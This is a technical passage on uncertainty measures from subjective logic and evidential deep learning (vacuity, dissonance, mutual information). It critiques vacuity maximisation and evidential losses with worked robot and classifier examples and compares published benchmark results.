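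The strange order makes more sense in terms of counts. Total evidence is $W(1 - u)/u$, so the opinion with the most vacuity has the least evidence. Vacuity maximisation therefore finds the fewest observations that could have produced these probabilities, supposing they came from adding observations to a prior.

With $W = K$ and equal base rates, the prior gives each action a Dirichlet parameter of 1, and the maximised opinion always corresponds to a distribution whose smallest parameter is still exactly 1. The probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give parameters of 18, 1 and 1, or 17 units of evidence. For 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the parameters are 50, 49 and 1, which takes 97 units. It takes a lot of evidence for the other two actions to push the last one from its starting value of 1/3 down to 0.01, and this is why the close contest has so little vacuity. ($W$ affects only the conversion to counts.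 The maximised vacuity itself does not depend on it, unlike a vacuity calculated from evidence.)

For real counts, the result is an upper bound on the vacuity. With $W = 2$, the urn with draws of 6, 1 and 1 has a vacuity of 0.20, a dissonance of 0.25, and projected probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. From these probabilities alone, vacuity maximisation gives a vacuity of 0.50 and a dissonance of 0, which is the opinion of someone who drew twice and got the first marking both times. Both sets of draws give the same probabilities, but the rule always returns the opinion for the shorter one, so the conflicting draws in the longer one are lost.

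The bound can still be informative for an urn. An observer who started from that prior and reports 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 must have seen many draws. The same inference fails for a softmax network, because training adjusts its scores to reduce the loss or raise the reward, without counting observations. Suppose a three-class network sees one unusual training example many times and learns to give its label a probability of 0.999, with 0.0005 for each of the other classes. The maximised vacuity is 0.0015, which corresponds to 1,997 units of evidence, although the network saw only one distinct example. It could produce the same output on an unfamiliar input, with no relevant examples at all.

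### The least likely action decides

With equal base rates, the rule simplifies to

$$u = K \min_i p_i$$

The vacuity is the smallest probability divided by the average probability, $1/K$. No other probability affects it, so the vectors (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) both have a vacuity of 0.15.

For three actions, the other measures are simple too. If the probabilities in descending order are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the belief masses are $p_1 - p_3$, $p_2 - p_3$ and 0. Therefore

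$$u = 3p_3, \qquad \mathrm{Diss} = 2(p_2 - p_3), \qquad \mathrm{Mono} = p_1 - p_2$$

With three actions, monosonance is the difference between the highest and second-highest probabilities, and dissonance is twice the difference between the second-highest and the lowest. All three measures, including vacuity, are based on gaps in the sorted list of probabilities. With four or more actions, dissonance depends on more than one gap, but it is still calculated from the same list.

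Vacuity and dissonance can be misleading when some actions are unavailable, because both depend on the smallest probability. Suppose a robot has four actions, each with a probability of 1/4, so the vacuity is 1 and the dissonance is 0. A safety rule then forbids one action, and the software sets its probability to 0 and rescales the others to 1/3 each. If the forbidden action stays on the list with its base rate of 1/4, the vacuity falls to 0 and the dissonance rises to 1, even though the robot has no new information about the three remaining actions and they are still equally likely.

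The same thing happens gradually if the network merely learns to avoid an action. If the avoided action has probability $q$, at most 1/4, and the other three share the rest equally, the vacuity is $4q$ and the dissonance is $1 - 4q$. At $q = 0.1$ they are 0.4 and 0.6, and at $q = 0.001$ they are 0.004 and 0.996. A policy that has learned only that one action leads to a crash would appear to have plenty of evidence, all of it conflicting.

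Removing forbidden actions from the list before the calculation fixes the first problem. The three legal actions then have base rates of 1/3, and the vacuity stays at 1. This is also consistent with Jøsang's 2018 article, which assumes that every listed outcome can in general occur. But the list's length now varies from state to state, which also produces odd results. If only one action is legal, its probability and base rate are both 1, so the vacuity is 1 even though there is nothing to decide.

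Learned avoidance has no such fix, and it is nearly universal when the list is long. A language model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary that may contain 100,000 of them. The average probability is then 0.00001. For the vacuity to reach even 0.1, every token, however absurd in the context, would need a probability of at least 0.000001. If the least likely token has a probability of $10^{-12}$, the vacuity is $10^{-7}$. In terms of the raw scores $z_i$,

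$$u = \frac{e^{z_{\min}}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so a single token with a very low score is enough to bring it close to 0. Many systems also discard all but the most likely tokens before sampling, which makes it exactly 0 if the full list is kept. The maximised opinion is then practically the dogmatic one, and the dissonance is practically what one would get by using the probabilities as belief masses.

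### Two actions leave no room for dissonance

Vacuity maximisation always brings at least one belief mass to 0. With two actions, at most one positive mass remains, so the dissonance is 0 for every possible output. An agent choosing between braking and not braking could give each a probability of 0.5 because of thousands of contradictory training episodes, and the calculated dissonance would still be 0.

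With two actions and equal base rates, vacuity varies between states but gives no information beyond predictive entropy. If the more likely action has probability $p$, the vacuity is $2(1 - p)$, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give a vacuity of 0.6. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, vacuity and entropy both fall steadily to 0, so they rank any set of states in the same order. They therefore have the same AUROC on every test, and they flag the same states when their thresholds are set to flag the same number.

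In the two-action case, dissonance under the dogmatic rule is twice the smaller belief mass, which is also $2(1 - p)$. The two rules therefore produce the same number for every output, but it represents conflict under the dogmatic rule and missing evidence under the other. An experiment that finds this number useful would support both interpretations equally, so it could not show that the network's problem was a lack of data.

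### Base rates define what ignorance looks like

All these cases used equal base rates. Unequal base rates can change the result considerably, because the rule compares each probability with its base rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Intent Analysis of Social Media* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a realistic set. As part of an experiment with a word-selecting agent, it applies vacuity maximisation to a classifier that sorts news posts by intent. The base rates are the shares of the five intents in the labeled data: 0.423 for sharing information, 0.275 for political campaigning, 0.135 for socialising, 0.086 for spreading rumours and 0.081 for venting emotion.

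If the classifier gives all five intents a probability of 0.2, the smallest ratio of probability to base rate is 0.2/0.423, so the vacuity is 0.47. Equal base rates would make it 1. With these base rates, the belief masses are 0 for sharing information and 0.07, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.16 for the other four intents, and the dissonance is 0.45. In effect, an even split counts as evidence for the rarer intents because their probabilities are higher than their base rates.

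A vacuity of 1 now occurs only when the five probabilities equal the five base rates. This holds for any base rates because $u = 1$ requires every probability to be at least as large as its base rate, and since both sets sum to 1, none can be larger. For a classifier, it is sensible to treat this case as complete ignorance, because a classifier that can learn nothing from its inputs minimizes the usual training loss by always outputting the label frequencies.

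A policy has no equally natural base rates. Its designer could use the overall frequency of each action, but a robot that usually turns left may do so because most routes require it, which is weak evidence about where to turn at an unfamiliar junction. Those frequencies also shift during training, so the vacuity of a state could change even if its action probabilities did not. Equal base rates avoid these problems by assuming that an ignorant agent would choose every action with equal probability. That assumption is reasonable for many policies before training, but a trained network need not return to equal probabilities in an unfamiliar state.

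Unequal base rates also break the match between vacuity and entropy when there are two actions. Jøsang's slides give the example of tuberculosis, which has a low base rate. It makes sense to say that a patient is probably not infected, with high uncertainty, but not that the patient is probably infected, with high uncertainty, because moving so far from the base rate takes evidence. With a base rate of 1%, a 0.5% probability of infection allows a vacuity of up to 0.5, whereas a 90% probability allows only about 0.1. The vacuity peaks at a probability of 1%, where the entropy is low, and is about 0.51 at 50%, where the entropy is highest. The dissonance is 0 throughout.

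### Jøsang's reasons for the rule

The 2018 article on merging opinions recommends vacuity maximisation for questions about single events, such as whether Oswald killed Kennedy. When several witnesses give opinions on that question, the merging rule adds up their evidence, which lowers the vacuity. Maximisation then raises the vacuity again without changing the projected probability. Jøsang's slides contrast the Oswald question with a coin toss, and the 2013 draft contrasts a coin toss with the question of life on another planet. In each comparison both probabilities may be 1/2, but only the coin's is held with confidence. Jøsang did not introduce maximisation as a way to find out how much data a network has seen.

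This reasoning does not carry over easily to a policy network. Reinforcement learning normally involves very many repeated trials, so the robot at the junction is more like the coin example than the assassination example. For repeatable cases like these, Jøsang derives vacuity from the amount of evidence, which is not available when only the action probabilities are known.

The 2013 draft has no section on the rule, but a passage on multiplying opinions contains a similar argument. One sensor estimates the sex of an egg, and another estimates which of two mutations it carries. Two methods of combining their opinions give the same four probabilities (0.629, 0.221, 0.111 and 0.039) but different vacuities, 0.02 and 0.09. Jøsang calls the method that gives 0.09 the safest because it preserves the most uncertainty. Fully maximising the vacuity would raise it to 0.0975, where the least likely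 combination has no belief left.

This caution is reasonable when overconfidence is the only danger, but false alarms also waste an operator's time. If three routes are equally good and the robot has travelled each of them a thousand times, a vacuity of 1 makes someone check a decision that needs no attention. The rule also isn't reliably cautious, since a confident output on an unfamiliar input gets a vacuity near 0 because no larger value is consistent with the output probabilities.

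The 2022 survey by Guo and colleagues, which Jøsang co-wrote, gives another reason for maximisation. An opinion with a vacuity near 0 hardly responds to new evidence, and maximisation makes it responsive again by offsetting past evidence. Suppose an observer has drawn each of three markings 1,000 times. With $W = 2$, one more draw of the first marking moves its probability from 0.3333 to 0.3336. After maximisation, the same draw would move it to 0.56, because the 3,000 earlier draws no longer count. This could be useful if someone may have swapped the urn. But maximisation deliberately discards evidence, so the vacuity it produces cannot also measure the evidence that was there.

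Guo and colleagues (2023) give a more practical reason for applying the rule to the intent classifier. They write that class probabilities "cannot reflect the level of vacuity", so they use the rule to create an opinion that includes a vacuity value. They are right about class probabilities, but the rule can't add the missing information about vacuity, because its only inputs are those same probabilities and a fixed set of base rates.

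### What the numbers can mean

Once the designer has fixed the base rates and the list of actions, vacuity and dissonance depend only on the action probabilities. Like entropy, they therefore cannot distinguish between the two stories about the robot, and its even split has a vacuity of 1 in both.

These values are only loosely tied to data, because changing the softmax temperature changes them even when what the network has learned stays the same. A system divides all the raw scores by the temperature before applying softmax, and engineers often raise the temperature to make an agent's choices more varied. At a temperature of 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a maximised vacuity of 0.27. At a temperature of 2, the same scores give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the vacuity rises to 0.56.

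Maximised vacuity could still correlate with the amount of data, because networks may well tend to give flatter outputs on unfamiliar inputs, which would raise vacuity there. But that information would already be in the probabilities, and could also be measured by entropy or the largest probability. With three or more actions, maximised vacuity ranks states differently from entropy, so it might be a better or worse summary of the probabilities for some purposes, which only experiments can settle. Information about the evidence itself has to come from another source, such as a network trained to output evidence. Whether such networks learn the right amount of evidence is a separate problem.

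Vacuity maximisation is easiest to justify as a description of the output. It commits as little belief as the probabilities permit, which is a more defensible default than claiming infinite evidence. It needs no retraining or access to the network's internals, so it works on any existing policy or classifier, and finding the vacuity takes one division per action. It also distinguishes two cases that call for different responses. When the robot's probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the high dissonance shows that waiting is effectively excluded, so an operator need only choose between left and right, which can be done quickly. When all three are near 1/3, the high vacuity shows that the policy has no preference. "Split preference" and "no preference" would be more accurate names for these cases than "conflicting evidence" and "missing evidence", which are guesses about their causes.

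## Mathematical tests of learned evidence

A network can also output evidence directly, so its opinion no longer has to come from its probabilities. Two outputs can then imply the same class probabilities but very different amounts of evidence. Most mathematical analyses since 2022 have found that training does not make those amounts follow the data.

### From evidence to an opinion

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) changes the last layer and the training loss of an ordinary image classifier. It replaces softmax with a function that has no negative outputs, such as ReLU, and treats the outputs as the evidence $e_k$ for each class. The opinion follows from the earlier formulas with $W = K$ and equal base rates. The Dirichlet parameters are $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ and sum to the strength $S$, so $b_k = e_k/S$, $u = K/S$ and $p_k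 = \alpha_k/S$.

In their ten-class example, one class has a belief mass of 0.8 and the vacuity is 0.2. The strength $S$ is then 10/0.2 = 50, and the evidence for that class is 0.8 × 50 = 40 units.

The same layer can also be used on a policy network. Suppose the warehouse robot's network outputs evidence of 12, 3 and 3 for left, right and wait. The Dirichlet parameters are 13, 4 and 4, and the strength is 21. The belief masses are 0.57, 0.14 and 0.14, the vacuity is 0.14 and the dissonance is 0.38. The robot acts on the projected probabilities, which are 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. Vacuity maximisation applied to those probabilities alone would have produced a vacuity of 0.57 and no dissonance.

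This design can at least represent the two stories about the robot differently, but it needs training data with a correct answer for every input. A robot that learns by imitating a human driver has such data, because the driver's actions can serve as labels. Reinforcement learning provides rewards instead of correct actions, so it needs a different loss.

### The loss and its penalty

For each training example, let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Sensoy and colleagues minimise the average squared distance between these labels and a probability vector drawn at random from the network's Dirichlet distribution, which works out to

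$$\sum_k (y_k - p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{p_k (1 - p_k)}{S + 1}$$

The first sum is the squared error of the projected probabilities. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as the total evidence grows. Two alternative losses based on logarithms produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results.

So far, the network can still produce large amounts of evidence for every class, as long as the correct one gets most of it. A penalty on evidence for the wrong classes discourages this. It resets the correct class's parameter to 1 and measures how far the resulting distribution is from uniform, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the correct action in the robot example is left, the penalty compares parameters of 1, 4 and 4 with 1, 1 and 1. A weight $\lambda$ multiplies the penalty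 and rises to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network does not settle on "no evidence" for hard examples before it has had time to learn them.

Sensoy and colleagues want the total evidence to shrink to zero for an example that the network cannot classify correctly. This is a reasonable aim for a warning signal, but it doesn't fit the interpretation of vacuity as missing data. A network can fail on an example because its training data contained few similar examples, or because it contained thousands with contradictory labels. In the second case the evidence is plentiful but conflicting, so vacuity should be low and dissonance high.

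If a network is flexible enough to output any evidence at each junction, minimising the loss exactly can make vacuity nearly 1 where data are abundant and nearly 0 where there is a single example. When a junction appears thousands of times in the training data with its labels split evenly among the three actions, the loss with $\lambda = 1$ is lowest at about 0.08 units of evidence per action. This gives a vacuity of 0.93 and a dissonance of 0.07, however many thousands of examples there are. When a junction appears only once, with one label, more evidence for that label always lowers the loss and the penalty does not apply to it, so the vacuity approaches 0 as training continues. Real networks share weights between inputs and stop training early, so their values should be less extreme.

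### Why labels are not enough

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that a better loss would not fix the problem, because ordinary labels lack the information that the network would need.

The main example is a coin with an unknown probability of heads. Labels are enough to learn that probability, because if 70% of the flips are heads, a prediction of 0.7 has a lower average loss than any other. To learn a Dirichlet distribution in the same way, the network would need a sample of probabilities drawn from that distribution. But the coin has only one true probability, so no such sample exists. The spread of the distribution is supposed to describe the learner's ignorance, which is not a property of the coin.

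The most obvious workaround is to average an ordinary loss over the distribution, as the 2018 squared-error loss does before its penalty is added. Suppose the first ten flips include seven heads. Beta distributions with parameters (7, 3) and (700, 300) both have a mean of 0.7, but the second has a lower average loss because it has less variance. Parameters of (7,000, 3,000) lower the loss further. The loss keeps falling as the evidence grows, so minimizing it pushes the model toward complete certainty after only ten flips. The same holds for any convex loss, including the usual logarithmic one, because by Jensen's inequality the average loss over a distribution is never below the loss at its mean.

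One of the logarithmic losses that Sensoy and colleagues rejected has the opposite defect of leaving the amount of evidence undetermined by the labels. It equals $-\log(\alpha_y / S)$, where $y$ is the correct class, which is the ordinary log loss of the projected probability. Parameters of (2, 1, 1) and (200, 100, 100) therefore give the same loss. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, tested a loss of this kind by training 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, varying only the random starting weights. The resulting parameters differed widely between runs. With a loss that averages over the distribution, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

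A penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution fixes both defects, but the best amount of evidence then depends on $\lambda$. Bengs and colleagues point out that this differs from ordinary Bayesian inference, where one prior applies to the whole dataset and its influence fades as data come in. Here, the penalty is added for every training example, so it grows as fast as the data and its influence never fades. The best amount of evidence also depends on the coin's bias. For a fair coin, a spread-out distribution reduces accuracy only slightly, so it may give a lower loss even when there are enough flips to estimate the probability very precisely.

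They turn this into theorems by requiring that uncertainty shrink, on average, as the sample grows, and that the distribution concentrate on the true probability with unlimited data. The unpenalised loss fails because its minimiser is a single point at every sample size. The penalised loss fails if $\lambda$ is too large or too small, although the proven ranges may not cover every value in between. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the proofs, which take the entropy of a single-point distribution to be 0 when it is minus infinity. The error affects the argument about the penalised loss, since an infinite penalty would rule out the single point for any positive $\lambda$. It doesn't affect the argument about the unpenalised loss, which needs only Jensen's inequality.

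The accompanying simulation provides weaker support than it appears to. Bengs and colleagues simulated coins with a 50% or 5% chance of heads, using 10 to 100,000 flips and several values of $\lambda$. They measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for a uniform distribution. With $\lambda = 0$, the uncertainty was 0 at every sample size, as the theory predicts. With $\lambda = 1$, the fair coin's uncertainty fell from 9.6 to 3.2 as the number of flips increased, which is roughly the desired behavior.

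This fall is odd, because a penalty applied to every example would make the best distribution depend on the share of heads but not on the number of flips. The reported values depend almost entirely on $\lambda$ divided by the number of flips. For instance, $\lambda = 0.1$ with 1,000 flips and $\lambda = 10$ with 100,000 flips both give 4.87. A penalty applied once to the whole dataset would produce this pattern, so the simulation may have used a loss closer to ordinary Bayesian inference than the one in the theorems. If so, it provides little evidence about the penalised loss that evidential networks use.

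### A target that ignores the amount of data

Shen and colleagues replaced the disputed argument with a more exact one. They showed that several losses from the literature, despite very different motivations, amount to matching the network's Dirichlet distribution to a fixed target. For the log loss averaged over the distribution, with a penalty on all evidence and a uniform prior, the target is

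$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{q_k}{\lambda}$$

where $q_k$ is the true probability of label $k$ for that input. A sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data would reach this target. The $q_k$ sum to 1, so the total evidence is $1/\lambda$ for every input, and the vacuity is

$$u = \frac{K}{K + 1/\lambda}$$

Once the network has fitted the training data, vacuity does not depend on the number of examples. For example, a junction from a busy aisle and one from a rarely visited corner have the same vacuity.

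The target also determines the dissonance. Each belief mass is $q_k$ times the constant $1 - u$, so the dissonance is $1 - u$ times what it would be if the label probabilities were the belief masses. On fitted data, it therefore ranks inputs exactly as the dogmatic rule from the previous section does. Any softmax classifier with accurate probabilities could produce the same ranking without an evidential layer.

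*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) derives the same constant in a different way and extends it to finite training sets. If a network minimises this loss perfectly on its training data, it outputs $1/\lambda$ units of evidence for each example's label and none for the other classes, so every training example has the same vacuity.

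A test of the result used 100,000 points from two well-separated clouds, with one class per cloud. For $1/\lambda$ equal to 1, 10 and 100, the formula gives vacuities of 0.667, 0.167 and 0.020, and the trained networks' averages matched all three to the third decimal. The standard deviation across points was at most 0.0021 in each of the six settings tested. These results confirm the role of $\lambda$, but they don't show whether the amount of data matters, because every network had the same 100,000 points.

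Shen and colleagues trained four kinds of evidential network on real training sets of different sizes and measured the average uncertainty on held-out inputs. Accuracy rose with more data, but uncertainty stayed almost constant. They measured uncertainty with mutual information, an entropy-based measure of model ignorance, so the result is indirect evidence about vacuity. The 2018 network was not one of the four.

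The 2018 loss penalises only evidence for wrong classes. Shen et al. and Carlotti et al. both analyse penalties on all evidence, so their constant does not apply to the 2018 loss. The table compares the vacuities that minimise the two losses at a three-way junction.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Log loss, penalty on all evidence, any labels | 2018 loss, all labels agree | 2018 loss, labels split evenly |
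|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.07 |

With the 2018 loss, vacuity does vary between inputs, but it depends on how much the labels disagree, which dissonance is meant to measure. In both cases, the designer can move the vacuity of the same junction from high to low by changing $\lambda$, and adding more examples with the same mix of labels has no effect.

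### Comparison with retrained networks

A constant vacuity is clearly wrong as a measure of missing data, but this does not establish what the right value is. Jürgens and colleagues proposed a standard based on retraining an ordinary network many times, each time on a new training set of the same size from the same source. The spread of the predictions for a given input shows how much the answer depends on which data happened to be in the training set. By this standard, an evidential network should report a similar spread after training only once.

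Their experiment used one numerical input and two classes. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and over that range the true probability of one class rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and fell back to 0.5. They retrained an ordinary network on 100 fresh datasets to get the reference spread, then compared it with the distributions from evidential networks of the same architecture. They did this for training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

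Without a penalty, the network that averaged its loss over the distribution showed almost no uncertainty for any input. With $\lambda = 0.01$, its intervals were wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there was no training data. Varying $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.5 did not bring them much closer. Jürgens and colleagues explain this with the idea of an uncertainty budget. The penalty weight fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, and if that total is too small, the network cannot match the reference, however the total is distributed among the examples.

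The reference spread is itself open to dispute as a standard. It depends on the architecture, the loss and the training procedure, and Jürgens and colleagues accept that it isn't necessarily the true epistemic uncertainty. Retrained networks could also all make the same wrong prediction on an unfamiliar input, and the reference spread would then understate the uncertainty. A Bayesian with a different prior would expect a different spread. Still, the mismatch is largest where there is little or no training data, which is where an operator would most want vacuity to work.

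### When a ranking is enough

The best defence of learned vacuity is that many uses don't need a correct amount of evidence. A score can flag unfamiliar inputs as long as it is higher for them than for familiar ones, and AUROC measures only this ranking. Jürgens and colleagues concede this, and suggest that it probably explains why evidential networks detect out-of-distribution inputs well. Shen and colleagues also consider the networks usable for this purpose.

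The defence is compatible with the theorems, which describe inputs that the training data cover. If all of these inputs have nearly the same low vacuity, an unfamiliar input will stand out whenever the network produces less evidence for it. This could plausibly happen because the network, as Sensoy and colleagues describe it, adds evidence when it detects learned patterns. A large circle, for example, counts as evidence for the digit zero. An image with none of the learned patterns should produce little evidence, but the letter O contains the same circle and could produce plenty of evidence for zero. Training on digits alone does not determine the output for letters, so the ranking has to be tested for each network and each kind of unfamiliar input.

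Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks to an existing type of detector, which is trained to give each input a score, called its energy, that is low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. The total strength $S$ in an evidential network plays the same role, but it is high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. On this view, $\lambda$ only controls how far apart the two groups can be. They tried values from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that smaller values consistently gave better detection. With ten classes, the formula above puts the vacuity of familiar inputs at 0.5 for the largest of these values and 0.001 for the smallest. The setting that detects best therefore makes familiar inputs look almost certain, regardless of how much the network has learned about them.

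So the defence applies to an operator who chooses a threshold by testing the network on inputs known to be familiar or unfamiliar. It doesn't apply to one who reads a vacuity of 0.2 as a particular amount of evidence, or who uses vacuity to find the familiar situations for which the robot needs more training data. If the theory is right, differences in vacuity among well-fitted inputs come from imperfect training or label disagreement.

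The formula $u = K/S$ depends on the choice of prior weight. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) leaves that choice open in its mapping between opinions and Dirichlet distributions. It also describes vacuity as often synonymous with epistemic uncertainty, and Jeong and colleagues still present evidential networks as a way to quantify that uncertainty. Treating vacuity as epistemic uncertainty is fair in subjective logic, where $S$ comes from counts, but is disputed for trained networks.

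Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Jürgens and colleagues list the total strength, mutual information, variance and entropy of the Dirichlet distribution as current measures. The total strength ranks inputs in the exact reverse order of vacuity. The other three also depend on how the evidence is divided among the classes, but they use the same Dirichlet parameters, so they cannot restore information about the data that training left out. Tuning the prior weight, which Chen and colleagues recommend, does not solve this problem either. Carlotti and colleagues acknowledge that tuning improves benchmark results, but object that the uncertainty still depends on a number someone picked.

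### Adding information about the data

Shen and colleagues get the information missing from labels from disagreement between networks. They train several ordinary classifiers on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network can therefore learn from a sample of probability vectors, which the coin example lacked. Its uncertainty fell as the training set grew, and it was among the best methods at detecting both unfamiliar inputs and mistakes. The method requires extra training, but the finished system needs only one network.

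Carlotti and colleagues instead measure how common inputs like the present one were in training. Their method uses an ordinary classifier for the class probabilities $\hat{p}_k(x)$ and a separate density estimator $\hat{d}(x)$, which is high in regions with many training inputs and low elsewhere. With $n$ training examples, the evidence and vacuity are

$$e_k = n \, \hat{d}(x) \, \hat{p}_k(x), \qquad u = \frac{K}{K + n \, \hat{d}(x)}$$

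This is again close to counting training examples, because the expected number in a small region around $x$ is proportional to $n$ times the density, and the class probabilities divide that number among the labels. Vacuity now falls as data are added and is higher where data are sparse. If both estimates converge to the truth, the Dirichlet distribution concentrates on the true label probabilities, which meets the second requirement of Bengs and colleagues.

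The table gives the average AUROC over four runs for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The deep ensemble consists of five separately trained ordinary networks.

| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Evidential network | Deep ensemble | Density-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Japanese characters | 0.912 | 0.983 | 0.9997 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of other things (CIFAR-100) | 0.759 | 0.907 | 0.900 |
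| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.752 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Spectra of galaxies and quasars (LAMOST) | Spectra of stars | 0.493 | 0.743 | 0.679 |

The density-informed method beats the plain evidential network in every comparison, but the plain network may be an unusually weak baseline here. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged only 75%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between runs, compared with 95% for the density-informed method. On the handwritten digits, the plain network reached 92%, whereas Sensoy and colleagues had reported 99.3%. Failed training probably explains some of its poor detection scores. The comparison with the ensemble is more informative. The ensemble outperforms the density-informed method on CIFAR-100 and, more clearly, on the spectra, but it has to run five networks for every input.

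Carlotti and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. Removing the density estimator lowered the AUROC on both CIFAR-10 tests to about 0.50, the level of guessing, while removing the classifier left it unchanged. The classifier has no effect because the class probabilities sum to 1 and drop out of the vacuity formula. All the information about unfamiliarity comes from the density estimate, and the subjective-logic formulas only convert it to a scale from 0 to 1.

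An earlier design, the Posterior Network, also based its evidence on density, and Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage for it on real data. Carlotti and colleagues attribute its weaker results to estimating the density of a learned representation of each input instead of the input itself. But their own method also uses learned features for CIFAR-10 and the spectra, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Their method tolerates errors in the density fairly well. On CIFAR-10, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the standardised log-density lowered the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.873 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.963 to 0.951 on house numbers.

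The resulting evidence is still not a literal count. Raw densities of images are too small for a computer to handle, so Carlotti and colleagues rescale the logarithm of the density to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training data. An image with an average log-density then has $\hat{d}(x) = 1$. With the 40,000 training images they used for CIFAR-10, such an image gets 40,000 units of evidence, as if every training image were a close neighbour, and a vacuity of 0.00025. An image ten standard deviations below the average gets about 1.8 units and a vacuity of 0.85. It is sensible that the second image has the higher vacuity, but a different rescaling would give different vacuities for the same images and data.

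## What entropy can and cannot distinguish

Even if a network had learned the right amount of evidence, vacuity and dissonance would be needed only if simpler measures missed something. Predictive entropy gives missing evidence and conflicting evidence the same value, which is why papers on evidential networks usually say that entropy falls short. However, a standard way of splitting entropy separates the two cases about as well as vacuity does.

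### The usual comparison

Hu and colleagues compare the Dirichlet parameters (50, 50, 50) and (1, 1, 1). Both give projected probabilities of 1/3, so both have a predictive entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats (1.585 bits). From the first case to the second, however, vacuity rises from 0.02 to 1 and dissonance falls from 0.98 to 0. They conclude that entropy cannot distinguish an input on the boundary between classes from an unfamiliar one.

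This comparison is uneven because predictive entropy depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, whereas vacuity and dissonance depend on all of its parameters. Every function of the mean alone fails the same test, including vacuity when it is derived only from action probabilities. A fair comparison must use an entropy measure that also depends on the whole distribution.

### Splitting entropy into two parts

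Suppose someone draws a probability vector at random from the Dirichlet distribution and computes its entropy, then repeats this many times. The mean of the results is the average entropy. Subtracting it from the predictive entropy leaves the mutual information:

$$I = H(\mathbb{E}[p]) - \mathbb{E}[H(p)]$$

For an urn, predictive entropy is the uncertainty about the next ball. Average entropy is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if someone revealed the urn's true proportions. Mutual information is the difference between the two, which equals the amount one more draw is expected to reveal about the proportions. This amount is large for the first draw from a new urn and shrinks almost to zero by the thousandth. Machine-learning researchers therefore read mutual information as epistemic uncertainty and average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty.

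For a Dirichlet distribution, the average entropy has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p)] = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{S}\,\bigl(\psi(S+1) - \psi(\alpha_i+1)\bigr)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. When the $\alpha_i$ are whole numbers, the bracket is a sum of fractions, $\frac{1}{\alpha_i+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{S}$. For (1, 1, 1) it is 1/2 + 1/3, or 0.833, and the mutual information is 1.099 − 0.833 = 0.265. For (50, 50, 50) the fractions run from 1/51 to 1/150 and add up to 1.092, so the mutual information is only 0.007.

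| Dirichlet parameters | Vacuity | Dissonance | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 1, 1 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.173 | 0.016 |
| 50, 50, 50 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.099 | 1.092 | 0.007 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.099 | 0.950 | 0.149 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |

*Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* rejects this split, arguing that neither part can distinguish an unfamiliar input from a conflicting one because average entropy is high and mutual information is low for both. But the mutual information of (1, 1, 1) is forty times that of (50, 50, 50), and any threshold between 0.007 and 0.265 separates them.

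Mutual information looks low to a reader who expects a scale from 0 to 1, because with no evidence it never exceeds 0.42 nats, however many classes there are. As a share of the maximum entropy, $\ln K$, it is then 0.24 for three classes, 0.16 for ten and 0.06 for a thousand, whereas vacuity is 1 in every case. Vacuity is therefore easier to interpret, but mutual information can still rank inputs correctly despite its low maximum.

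Average entropy is a poorer substitute for dissonance. With no evidence, dissonance is 0, but average entropy is still 0.833 because most vectors drawn from a flat distribution are fairly spread out. High average entropy therefore indicates conflict only when mutual information is low, whereas dissonance indicates conflict without a second measure.

### How closely mutual information follows vacuity

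Rearranging the formulas shows how similar mutual information and vacuity are:

$$I = \frac{1}{S}\Bigl(\sum_i h(\alpha_i) - h(S)\Bigr), \qquad h(x) = x\,\bigl(\psi(x+1) - \ln x\bigr)$$

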